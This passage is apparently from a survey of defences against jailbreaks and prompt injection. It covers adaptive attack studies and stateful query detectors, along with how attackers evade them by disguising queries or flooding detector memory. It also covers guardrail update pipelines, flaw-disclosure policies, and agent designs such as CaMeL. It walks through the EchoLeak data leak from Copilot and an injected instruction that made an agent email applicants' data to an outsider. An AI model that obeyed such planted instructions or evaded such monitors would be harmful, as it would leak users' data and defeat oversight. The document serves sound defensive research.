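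Rando and colleagues also consider the objection that the problem only looks harder because researchers have moved from toy versions of it to real security. They agree that demonstrating a real danger is useful even if nobody can define it exactly. But they think scientific progress needs problems with precise rules, like defending against small changes to images, and doubt that researchers who can't solve those will solve vaguer ones. Anthropic's bounty shows a possible compromise. It made success fairly clear by using eight or ten fixed questions and judging answers against those of an unguarded model, but participants could still write any prompt they liked.

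Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images. An image classifier can't rule out the answer "guacamole", because some images do show guacamole, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that are harmless by themselves. They also doubt methods that look for signs of trouble inside the model, because similar detectors for images failed once attackers adapted to them. Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work, relies partly on such a method, its probe, and argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its output. Its evidence so far is the 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version by people who could not see inside the model.

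Independent tests also found that adaptive attacks worked better than fixed ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 against four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three language models checked each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Most of the successes came from attacks that kept adjusting to the model's answers.

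In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li measured the effect of persistence in 21 scenarios involving AI agents. An automated attacker succeeded 0–1% of the time on its first attempt and 8.3–19.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Simple repetition, rather than adaptation, could account for much of the increase, because 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time.

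The averages also hid weaknesses in particular scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.3% of cases overall and against GPT-5.4 in 11.1%, too small a difference to rank them. But in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. An attacker who knew this would choose that scenario. The models had no memory of earlier attempts in these tests, but an operator who kept a record would have seen up to 14 failed attempts before the final one.

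## Detecting attacks and responding quickly, 2019–2026

In stateful detection, an operator keeps a record of earlier inputs and looks for an attack in progress, instead of judging each input by itself. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed this for image classifiers that people can use only through an account, because most attempts to recognise a single adversarial image had failed.

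### What an attacker's queries give away

A black-box attacker can't compute the gradient, so they estimate it by sending many slightly different versions of one picture and comparing the answers. They then change the picture slightly in the best direction and repeat the process. This produces thousands of nearly identical pictures from one source, whereas most customers send pictures of different things.

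The detector stores each account's recent queries and measures how far a new picture is from the 50 most similar ones:

**average distance = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₅₀) / 50**

If the average falls below a threshold, the operator cancels the account. A neural network converts each picture into 256 numbers for comparison, because even a slight rotation changes most of the pixels. Chen and colleagues trained it to give similar numbers to altered copies of the same picture and different numbers to different pictures. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

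Two standard attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier always succeeded eventually, but the detector flagged them many times. One attack averaged 14,720 queries and 288 detections, and the other averaged 325,200 queries and 6,377 detections. The detector flagged both about once every 51 queries. This is its maximum rate because it needs 50 stored pictures for comparison and starts again after each detection. An attacker who lost an account with each detection would need hundreds of accounts to produce one adversarial example.

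The researchers then attacked their own detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can disguise each query, for example by changing the picture's brightness, so that the queries look less alike but should still get the same answer. With the best disguise, produced by a neural network trained for the purpose, the attack succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections on average. A simpler detector that compared pixels would have detected the same attack only 12 times.

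An attacker could avoid detection by waiting for the operator's record of queries to expire. If the operator keeps queries for 100 hours, avoiding 97 detections takes 9,700 hours, or more than a year. If the operator instead keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending random pictures. That takes about 970,000 queries, which would have cost roughly $1,500 at Google's 2019 price for its image service, compared with $20 without a detector. Storing the 100-hour record would cost the operator at most $0.14 per user each month.

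The threshold is harder to choose than these figures suggest. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.1% of pictures, an honest customer who sent 1,000 pictures would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one. Chen and colleagues accept that a real service might need a lower rate. Some honest customers also send very similar pictures, such as stills from a security camera, an example given in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). A stricter detector catches more attacks but also flags more of these customers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses this trade-off mathematically.

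Stateful detection also misses an attacker who prepares the picture on a substitute model and sends it only once. It doesn't help against someone who will accept any mistake, either. The classifier in the experiment was 92% accurate, so that attacker would find an error after about 13 ordinary pictures.

Researchers designed later detectors to fix some of these weaknesses. *Blacklight* (2020) criticised the original design for resetting after each detection, which let a persistent attacker with several accounts continue. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) showed that attackers could adapt to the newer detectors as well.

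### Robust models give detectors more time

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) measured how visible attackers are during reconnaissance, while they are still looking for a way in. They attacked two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, 100 times each with two methods. Without a detector, every attack succeeded. They then added Blacklight, a detector that raised an alarm if a query closely resembled one of the previous 50.

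| Attack | Model | Average queries needed, no detector | Attacks that succeeded before Blacklight caught them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's gradient | Ordinary | 7 | 41% |
| Uses the model's gradient | Adversarially trained | 21 | 7% |
| Uses only the model's outputs | Ordinary | 63 | 24% |
| Uses only the model's outputs | Adversarially trained | 72 | 13% |

Adversarial training alone stopped none of these attacks, because the attacker could keep trying. But it slowed them down enough for the detector to catch most of them. This is some of the clearest evidence for workable robustness. The gradient attack is the less realistic of the two, since an attacker who had the model's parameters would normally practise on a private copy.

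These attackers did not know about the detector. In a second test, attackers sent harmless pictures between the steps of the attack to fill the detector's memory. With 35 harmless pictures between steps, they still succeeded only about a quarter of the time, but with more than that they almost always succeeded. The second attack took about 15 steps against the robust model, so hiding it would take roughly 500 harmless pictures, which would cost less than $1 at the price Chen and colleagues used. A memory of 50 queries is therefore far too short for a real service. The attacker does have to guess how long the memory is, though, and will get caught if the guess is too low or pay for unnecessary queries if it is too high.

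An attacker can learn about the detector only slowly by watching which accounts the operator cancels. Chen and colleagues calculated that even a well-planned experiment reveals about 5.6 bits per lost account, or roughly the answers to six yes-or-no questions. The operator can reveal less by delaying cancellations.

An operator has to compare each query with queries from all accounts to catch attackers who spread theirs over many accounts. Eykholt and colleagues tested whether this would cause false alarms by running Blacklight on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands, and it raised none. For photographs like the landmark ones, this puts the false positive rate below about 0.003% with 95% confidence, but the test included no images like those from a security camera.

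They also accuse researchers of judging defences much more strictly than attacks. One example is a published attack on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. Even the version with partial knowledge assumed that the attacker, a doctor or nurse, knew of 24,749 of a week's 82,498 record requests. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140. To learn of the rest, the attacker would probably need help from the hospital's IT staff, who could bypass the software anyway.

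Defenders still need to test against well-informed attackers, as the history of broken defences shows. But a test that gives the attacker all the information at the start can't measure how much work a defence adds to obtaining it.

### Judging a defence by its recovery

Most tests of robustness end when an attack succeeds. In *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) proposed continuing the test to measure how quickly the defender recovers. They doubted that defenders could prepare for every attack in advance. In their earlier comparison of image defences, the best defence classified only 3.3% of pictures correctly under the worst of a wide range of attacks.

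They call a defence resilient if it meets four conditions. It must stay accurate on ordinary inputs and keep resisting attacks it has already seen. When a new type of attack appears, the defence must also satisfy

**error on the new attack ≤ b at first, and ≤ a after a time Δt.**

Here a is the error rate the operator accepts for familiar attacks, and b is a higher rate that the operator tolerates temporarily.

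Counting repair time can change how two systems rank, as an invented example shows. A new attack succeeds against system A 30% of the time and against system B 60% of the time, but developers need ten days to repair A and only one day to repair B. At 1,000 attempts a day, 3,000 attacks succeed against A before it is repaired, compared with 600 against B. An ordinary robustness test would still rank A first because it measures only how often attacks succeed.

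The result depends on when Δt begins. In the full definition, it begins when the attacker starts using the new method, so an attack that nobody notices counts against the defender. Dai and colleagues also describe an easier version, in which Δt begins when the defender learns how the attack works. This version leaves out the time spent detecting the attack, which may be most of the total.

The full version raises problems that researchers had not solved. The defender sees the altered input but not the original or its correct label. A model trained to resist a new attack may lose its resistance to an old one, and an attacker can poison the examples used to train it. Adversarial training usually needs many examples, but a fast recovery has to work with a few.

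### Learning from one jailbreak

Peng and colleagues tested whether a few examples of a jailbreak strategy could be enough to defend language models against it. They collected six known strategies and applied them to three models, each protected by a filter that checked the user's prompt. The defenders saw one successful example of each strategy. Another language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, covering different harmful requests, and the defenders used these to update the filter.

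Peng and colleagues tested five defense methods against familiar attack strategies applied to new requests, and against a modified version of each strategy that the defenders had not seen. The best method, retraining the filter itself, cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the familiar strategies and more than 15-fold on the modified ones.

In a hypothetical case where a jailbreak worked 60% of the time before the update, a 240-fold reduction would lower its success rate to 0.25%, and a 15-fold reduction would lower it to 4%. Someone who reused the published jailbreak would then need about 400 attempts on average to succeed, while someone who modified it would need 25. An update that stops most users of a jailbreak may therefore only delay the person who invented it.

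Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the defenders retrained the filter on repeated copies of the original examples, jailbreaks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests. With the full set of imitations, the average fell to about 1.3%. A method that wrote text-matching rules also did well on the familiar strategies, but did much worse on the modified ones.

After retraining, the filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts. That result may be too favourable, because the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same collection of conversations. The modified strategies were also fixed in advance, so the experiment included no attacker who studied the retrained filter and searched for a way past it.

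Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer would discover a successful jailbreak after the model had answered. They measured how many examples a defence needed, but not how long it would take to find those examples and release the update. They expected rapid response to work best when each successful jailbreak does little harm, or when an attacker has to use the model for a long time to achieve anything. If a single answer could do great damage, they thought rapid response alone might be inadequate.

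### How Cisco turns a new attack into a filter

The network equipment maker Cisco sells guardrails to companies that use language models. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe how its engineers keep these guardrails up to date. They model their work on antivirus software, and one of them, Konstantin Berlin, previously led AI work at Sophos. They say that attackers can get past every current detection system under some conditions.

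The process starts every night, when software collects the previous day's research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports. Analysts can add other material, including the company's own research. The software removes duplicates and gives each item a priority score:

**P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3**

T is the priority of the attack technique, M the priority of the affected models, S the credibility of the source and E the ease of carrying out the attack. Each runs up to 5, and so does the result. Take a research paper that describes an important technique (T = 4) against a leading model (M = 5). Papers that nobody has reviewed get a low credibility score (S = 2), and the attack is fairly easy (E = 4). The score is

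**P = (4 + 2.5 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 3.5 out of 5.**

The same attack would score 4.5 if a more credible source (S = 5) had reported it. The source affects the result as much as the technique does, although Swanda and colleagues describe the technique as the main factor. E also includes whether engineers can write a simple rule against the attack and whether examples are available, so an attack that is hard to block may score lower than an equally dangerous one that is easy to block. This makes the score more suitable for allocating work that can be finished quickly than for measuring danger.

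Items above a threshold go to human analysts. A language model drafts a report, which an analyst checks and corrects. If the attack has a recognisable pattern, the analyst writes a signature, a rule that matches particular text. Cisco uses YARA for this, a tool originally made for identifying malware. A signature can block the known form of an attack without retraining, but it is poor at catching variations.

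Engineers first run a new signature on all the prompts in Cisco's database and check which verdicts change. They then test it as part of the complete guardrail and release it to customers gradually. Because a signature either matches a prompt or doesn't, its effect is fairly easy to predict.

Meanwhile, the team adds the new technique to a program that applies known attacks, including ones spread over several messages, to a list of harmful requests. This gives the learned models training examples before the company has seen many real attacks. People check a sample of the labels, which have to be extremely accurate. If a guardrail should wrongly block only one legitimate prompt in 1,000, but five in 1,000 labels are wrong, the engineers can't reliably tell whether it meets that target.

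Retraining a model can change its classifications in unexpected ways, so Cisco tests retrained models for longer. After tests on stored prompts, the new version runs in shadow mode alongside the old one. Both classify customers' prompts, but only the old version's classifications take effect, and engineers compare the results. If the new model wrongly blocks 0.2% of legitimate prompts and the old one 0.1%, then in 1,000 legitimate prompts there would be about two mistakes instead of one, which could be chance. In 100,000 there would be about 200 instead of 100, which is a clear warning. For customers who don't let Cisco see their prompts, the engineers have to rely on synthetic or previously collected ones.

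If the new version passes, Cisco moves customers to it gradually. Engineers never alter a released version but install the new one alongside it, so they can move customers back immediately if something goes wrong. Swanda and colleagues cite several cases to justify this caution in which security companies disrupted their own customers, including the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

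Cisco's process resembles the systems that Facebook, Google and Twitter had built years earlier in combining quick rules to stop current attacks with slower models to catch later ones. People review the material before a model learns from it, which reduces the risk of poisoning. The paper claims that customer use has confirmed the system's effectiveness, but it gives no detection rates or comparison with a simpler system. Its authors work for the company that sells the product.

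### Bans, bounties and reports of flaws

OpenAI, Anthropic and other model providers also act against the people behind attacks by banning accounts that they catch misusing their models and publishing threat reports about some of the cases. A banned attacker needs only a new account to continue, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The reports can help other companies recognise the same group. The number of banned accounts, like Google's count of refused advertisements, is a poor measure of success because it also rises when there is more abuse.

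Providers can't find every weakness themselves, so they rely partly on reports from outsiders. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability, 40% offered rewards, and only 18% mentioned problems specific to AI. Among the companies that make the models, 48% mentioned such problems and only 8% lacked a channel.

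Many companies don't want reports about jailbreaks. Only three of the 11 policies that mentioned them accepted them as vulnerabilities, compared with ten of 14 for prompt injection and nine of ten for attempts to copy a model. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Some providers handle jailbreaks separately, as Anthropic does with its bounty for universal jailbreaks. A company that refuses to pay for jailbreaks may still address them, but outsiders have less reason to report them.

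Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure to deal with such disagreements. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits, which covers problems such as bias as well as security. Developers would have to describe a model's purpose and limits in more detail, software would check whether a reported problem is reproducible, and an independent panel would settle disputes. Cattell and colleagues want evidence of a pattern for most flaws, because every model makes some mistakes, but they accept that certain mistakes are serious enough to count even once. Such a panel could have ruled on the disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 if Anthropic had published clear enough limits beforehand.

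Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to report it to each company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most asked for the model's name but not for other details developers need to reproduce the problem, such as the model's version or the product in which the problem appeared.

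FLARE-AI is an attempt by Longpre and colleagues at a common form for reporting AI flaws. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and follow-up questions appear only where they apply. The person reporting can send the result to many developers, security agencies and databases at once, in a format their software can read. The designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports, to reduce the risk that attackers steal a list of unrepaired flaws. Longpre and colleagues tried prototypes with security researchers but had not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

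### Which measures of speed are public

Published figures cover parts of the response, but not the whole time from the start of an attack to its end.

| Source | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One example of each strategy is enough for a large improvement | Hours needed to find the example and release the new filter |
| Swanda and colleagues | Nightly collection of threats; model updates over "several days to weeks" | Time needed to release a signature; time for which attacks succeed |
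| Piao and colleagues | 65% of policies that mention AI promise a response by a certain time | How often companies keep the promise; time needed for repairs |

A promised response may only mean that somebody will read the report, not that anyone will repair the problem. Older figures are also incomplete. Twitter and Proofpoint both measured their updates in minutes, but neither reported how long attacks had succeeded before anyone noticed.

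A provider can often work out afterwards how long an attack lasted. Cisco already compares its stored prompts with its signatures to look for gaps. If the oldest matching prompt dates from 1 March, an analyst noticed the attack on 9 March and the signature went live on 10 March, the attack lasted at least nine days, although the response took only one. The stored prompts would also show roughly how many attempts got through. Publishing these figures after the repair would reveal little to attackers, who already know when their attack stopped working.

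### Penetrate and patch

Software security specialists have reason to dislike this approach. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) describes how companies in the 1990s waited for hackers to find a bug, repaired it and waited for the next one, a practice known as "penetrate and patch". The repairs seemed like progress because there was always another bug to fix, but they didn't change the careless design that produced the bugs. After several years, specialists concluded that engineers had to build security in from the start. McGraw and colleagues saw the same mistake being repeated in machine learning, and listed 78 risks for engineers to consider while designing a system.

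Cisco's engineers would reply that they have no choice. A programmer who understands a bug in ordinary software can usually remove it, and knows how to avoid others like it. Nobody knows how to build a language model that resists every harmful prompt, however carefully its developers design it. If new attacks are going to appear anyway, the speed of the repairs determines how many remain open:

**average number of open attacks = new attacks per week × weeks needed to close each one**

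If two new attacks appear each week and each takes ten and a half days to fix, three are unfixed on average. If the attacks appear at random, at least one is unfixed about 95% of the time. Cutting the repair time to one day reduces the average to about 0.3 and the time with at least one unfixed attack to about 25%.

The formula also supports part of the objection. Even the faster team leaves the system open to attack a quarter of the time and can never stop working. Better design could reduce the number of new attacks or the harm each one does, which quick repairs cannot do. It can also make the repairs safer. McGraw and colleagues rank models that keep learning while in use among the ten most important risks, because attackers can gradually retrain them. An engineer who takes this risk seriously would have a person review a suspected attack before the next update, and accept a slower response.

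### Guardrails and false confidence

Schulhoff, who ran HackAPrompt, an early public competition in prompt injection, criticises AI security products in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. In a typical sale, he writes, a security company runs an automated attack on a customer's model, finds thousands of harmful answers and offers a guardrail as the solution. The demonstration proves little, since such attacks work on every model. The guardrail then scores well on a fixed list of prompts that people wrote to fool other systems. Schulhoff, who worked with Nasr and colleagues on their study of twelve defences, points out that adaptive attacks broke the guardrails too, and that contestants kept trying when a guardrail slowed them down. He fears that customers who trust these products will take risks they would otherwise avoid.

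His argument from the number of possible prompts is weaker. He calculates that this number has about a million digits, so a guardrail that stops 99% of attacks could still miss an enormous number of them. But almost all of those prompts are meaningless, and an attacker can try only a tiny share of the rest. How long it takes to find an attack, and whether anybody notices the search, matter more than how many attacks exist. Contestants also have a prize to win and lose nothing by failing, whereas a real attacker may lose an account or reveal a method.

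Schulhoff has his own commercial interest, as he sells AI security courses and tests. He does agree that companies benefit from observing what their models do. A guardrail can provide some of that information, because every prompt it blocks is a possible sign of an attack, but this helps only if somebody looks at the alerts. A team that does no monitoring, like those of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed, would get little more than the filtering.

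Swanda and colleagues promise fast updates rather than immunity, so they avoid the worst of the criticism. A customer still needs to know how often adaptive attacks get past the product, how many legitimate prompts it blocks, and how long the vendor takes to fix it. Their paper gives no figures for the first two, and its only figure for the third is that a model update takes days or weeks.

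## Limiting what a deceived AI agent can do, 2022–2026

A guardrail failure can do more damage in an AI agent than in a simple chatbot. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as email, a web browser or a program that runs code, so one mistake can send a company's files to a stranger. Adaptive attackers got past every filter that Nasr and colleagues tested. Developers therefore also try to build agents so that a successful prompt injection does little harm.

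### Why a language model can't keep data apart from instructions

The software developer Simon Willison chose the name "prompt injection" in 2022 because the attack reminded him of SQL injection. Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The website sends the database a fixed command with a gap in it, such as "find the orders of customer ___", and sends the customer's name separately. The database treats the name as data, whatever characters it contains, so an attacker cannot use it to insert a command.

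In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that language models don't separate instructions from data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model only predicts the next token. In the NCSC's example, a recruiter uses a model to check whether a CV meets a job's requirements, and the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to give its contents less weight, but both methods try to add a distinction that the technology doesn't make. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy.

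David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program but not in a language model, so they have to reduce how often attacks succeed and how much harm results. Marking external text can help make attacks succeed less often. To limit the harm, he recommends restricting the model's actions with ordinary program code, because an attacker who controls the model can do anything its tools allow. If the remaining risk is intolerable, he advises against using a language model for the task.

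Willison puts less value on making successful attacks rarer. He argues that a detector that stops 99% of attacks is a failure, because an attacker will look for the other 1%. A watchful defender may notice the failed attempts, but an attacker can easily email 100 different people, and a single success may be enough.

### One email and no limits

Suppose Anna works for a manufacturer and has an assistant that can read her email, open her files and send email in her name. A stranger sends her an email that asks for the company's price list and also contains hidden instructions. Anna tells the assistant to send the file that the stranger wants.

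If the assistant has no limits, the stranger can do whatever the assistant can. The assistant could send every contract on Anna's computer to an outside address and then delete the email that told it to. It could also write to her colleagues. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a message that asks a colleague to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. Such a message could do as much damage as leaking the contracts, even though no data leaves the company.

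Something close to the first outcome was possible in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025. One email from an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential data from the recipient's files and messages. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. The leak could occur when they later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

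Copilot could not send email by itself. The data got out because the software that displayed Copilot's answer automatically contacted an outside address, a route that a list of Copilot's official tools would not have included. Microsoft had installed three defenses, but each failed. The classifier for catching injected instructions missed the email, the filter for removing outgoing links missed one type of link, and the list of approved sites from which the software could load content included a Microsoft service that passed the request on to the attacker.

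Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished repairing it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. There was no evidence that criminals had used it. The repair took about four months, during which customers' safety depended on nobody else finding the flaw. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly also added options to stop Copilot from accessing external messages in some situations, though its answers may then lack relevant information.

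### Taking privileges away

David C recommends a rule that emerged from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger can't open Anna's files or send mail in her name, so the assistant can't either once it has read the stranger's email. The worst outcome is then a misleading summary on Anna's screen, provided that the assistant had not already opened private files and that its answers can't trigger requests to outside addresses, as Copilot's did. The drawback is that Anna has to find the price list and send it herself.

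Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is less strict. It lists three properties and allows an agent to have at most two of them in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Anna's assistant has all three. To comply, its developers could let it read mail only from trusted senders, or block its access to her private data. They could also let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval. An agent may also change its properties during a session. For example, it can search the internet, then lose the ability to communicate, and then open internal files.

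Meta presents the rule as protection against the most serious consequences of prompt injection, not as a complete defence. For example, letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients would keep the contracts inside the company, but the stranger could still have it write to the firm's accountant in Anna's name. For this reason, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had warned against treating messages within an organisation as safe.

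### Plans that a stranger can't change

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each pattern restricts what the agent can do.

In the strictest pattern, the action selector, the model translates the user's request into one of several prepared actions and never sees the results. If Anna's assistant had a prepared action for sending the price list to whoever wrote the open email, the hidden instructions would never reach the model. But the developers would have to foresee everything Anna might want.

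A more flexible assistant can write a plan before it opens the email: read the email, find the file and reply to the sender. The hidden instructions can't add a step, so the assistant won't delete the email or write to the accountant. But they can still affect what the planned steps contain. At worst, the assistant attaches a confidential contract instead of the price list, and the stranger receives it in the reply Anna asked for.

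Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as a stranger's email, but has no tools. A privileged model plans and uses the tools without ever seeing that text. If the email requests a file, the privileged model gets only a placeholder for the file's name, such as $FILE, and ordinary software fills in the real name when attaching the file.

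The stranger's text therefore never reaches the model that chooses the actions, but it can still make the quarantined model name the wrong file. The stranger could then receive the same contract as before. Developers can prevent this by restricting the quarantined model's answers to a list of public documents, so that the worst outcome is that the stranger receives the wrong brochure. The quarantined model can also reveal confidential details if it drafts the reply after reading both the email and Anna's contracts.

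The same separation works for large numbers of documents. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no to a question such as whether the file is an invoice. Another model then sends the invoices to the accounts department. A malicious file can cause the model reading it to mistake it for an invoice, but it can't affect how the system treats other files.

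Context minimisation defends against users who are themselves the attackers. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and try to talk it into a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's words before the model writes its answer. This would not help Anna, who has no reason to attack her own assistant. The remaining pattern, code-then-execute, replaces the plan with a computer program, which makes it possible to check the data as well as the steps.

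### Tracking where data came from

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, even though its designers had found a flaw in his own proposal. In the designers' example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can alter the notes can make the quarantined model in Willison's proposal return a different address, so that the assistant sends the document to the attacker.

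In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan in a restricted version of the programming language Python. For Anna's request, a simplified program might look like this:

```
email = get_open_email()
name  = ask_quarantined_model("Which file does the sender want?", email)
file  = open_file(name)
send_email(recipient=email.sender, attachment=file)
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, the software that carries out each line. The interpreter attaches tags to every piece of data, recording where the data came from and who may read it. When the program combines several pieces of data, the result inherits their restrictions. In simplified form,

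**sources of the result = every source of its inputs**

**permitted readers of the result = only people who may read all of its inputs.**

Before using a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. One policy might allow the assistant to send a message only if the recipient may read everything in it. Suppose Anna and her colleague Ben may read the contract, while Anna and the stranger may read the email. Only Anna may read a reply based on both documents, so the interpreter either blocks sending it to the stranger or requires Anna's approval first. The price list is open to everyone, so the interpreter sends a reply containing it without delay.

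At worst, the stranger now gets the wrong public document. That depends on accurate tags, since a contract marked public by mistake could still leave the company. It also depends on sensible policies. Willison, who has worked on web application security for two decades, was nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about such policies.

The tracking software can also have gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's tracking restarts whenever a program fails and the system tries again. Whether an attempt fails can depend on a secret, such as whether a bank balance is above a certain amount, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question. Twenty such answers can identify any whole number up to a million. Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, on an interpreter whose tracking rules they proved sound with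 the proof checker Lean.

Another gap appears when several agents work together. If Anna's assistant passes the stranger's text to a second agent that handles outgoing mail, the second agent treats the message as a request from its user, which gives the hidden instructions Anna's authority. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) with three agents that each ran CaMeL. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database made the last agent also email the applicants' details to an outsider. Their fix gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instruction channel.

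### How much security costs in usefulness

Researchers usually measure these trade-offs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel. It hides instructions for 35 malicious goals in the data the agent reads. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), CaMeL, which provides a security guarantee, completed 77% of the tasks, slightly fewer than the 84% completed by an undefended agent.

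Later tests found larger losses in task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with five models and no data policies, so they tested only the fixed plans and the separation of the two models. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, and to zero with separate channels. Zero successes in 949 attempts per model are still consistent with a true rate of up to 0.4%. On a different benchmark, of professional tasks, CaMeL completed 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks on average than undefended agents. The loss was 13.4 points for the two most capable models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. CaMeL requires a model to write a program before seeing any data, which is difficult, and more capable models seem to do it better.

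The table compares three ways of restricting or filtering what an agent does. Progent uses rules to limit which tools an agent may use and with which inputs. PIGuard is one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke. Its figures come from *AutoDojo* (2026), which tested it with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The figures for CaMeL come from Garby and colleagues and cover only the banking tasks.

| Change | Tasks completed without attack: before | After | Attacks that succeeded: before | After |
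|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding Progent's rules | 79.4% | 76.3% | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Adding the PIGuard filter | 89.5% | 54.4% | under 10% | 0%, or 8.2% with adaptive attacks |
| Adding data policies to CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| Adding data policies to CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |

The rows use different models and attacks, so only the changes within a row are comparable. Progent's rules made the agent only slightly less useful in normal operation, and under attack it completed 61.3% of tasks with them and 54.0% without. The filter reduced usefulness far more and still failed against attackers who adapted. Restrictions therefore don't necessarily limit an agent's usefulness more than filters do.

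CaMeL's data policies prevented only five successful attacks in 622 runs here, while nearly halving the number of completed tasks. The fixed plan already provided much of the protection, since in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a step that would never be in the plan, such as a payment when the user had asked only for a summary of recent transactions. These results probably understate the policies' value because the attacks were not adapted to CaMeL. An attacker who knew that the plan was fixed would concentrate on the data inside it, where only the policies offer protection.

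Some of the lost tasks can't be done safely by any system of this kind. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the file has to determine the payment. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard, another system with strict data policies, completed 15 of 21 messaging tasks without its policies and 8 with them. Its designers concluded that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit."

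Randori handles such tasks by letting the planning model approve particular uses of untrusted data before the model sees any of that data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks. Given the small sample, that is about the same as CaMeL's rate without policies. Across three models, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

### Attacks within the user's own request

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, so the agent followed the user's instructions and made the wrong payment. Removing the agent's power to approve such uses of data blocked the attack but made the legitimate task impossible.

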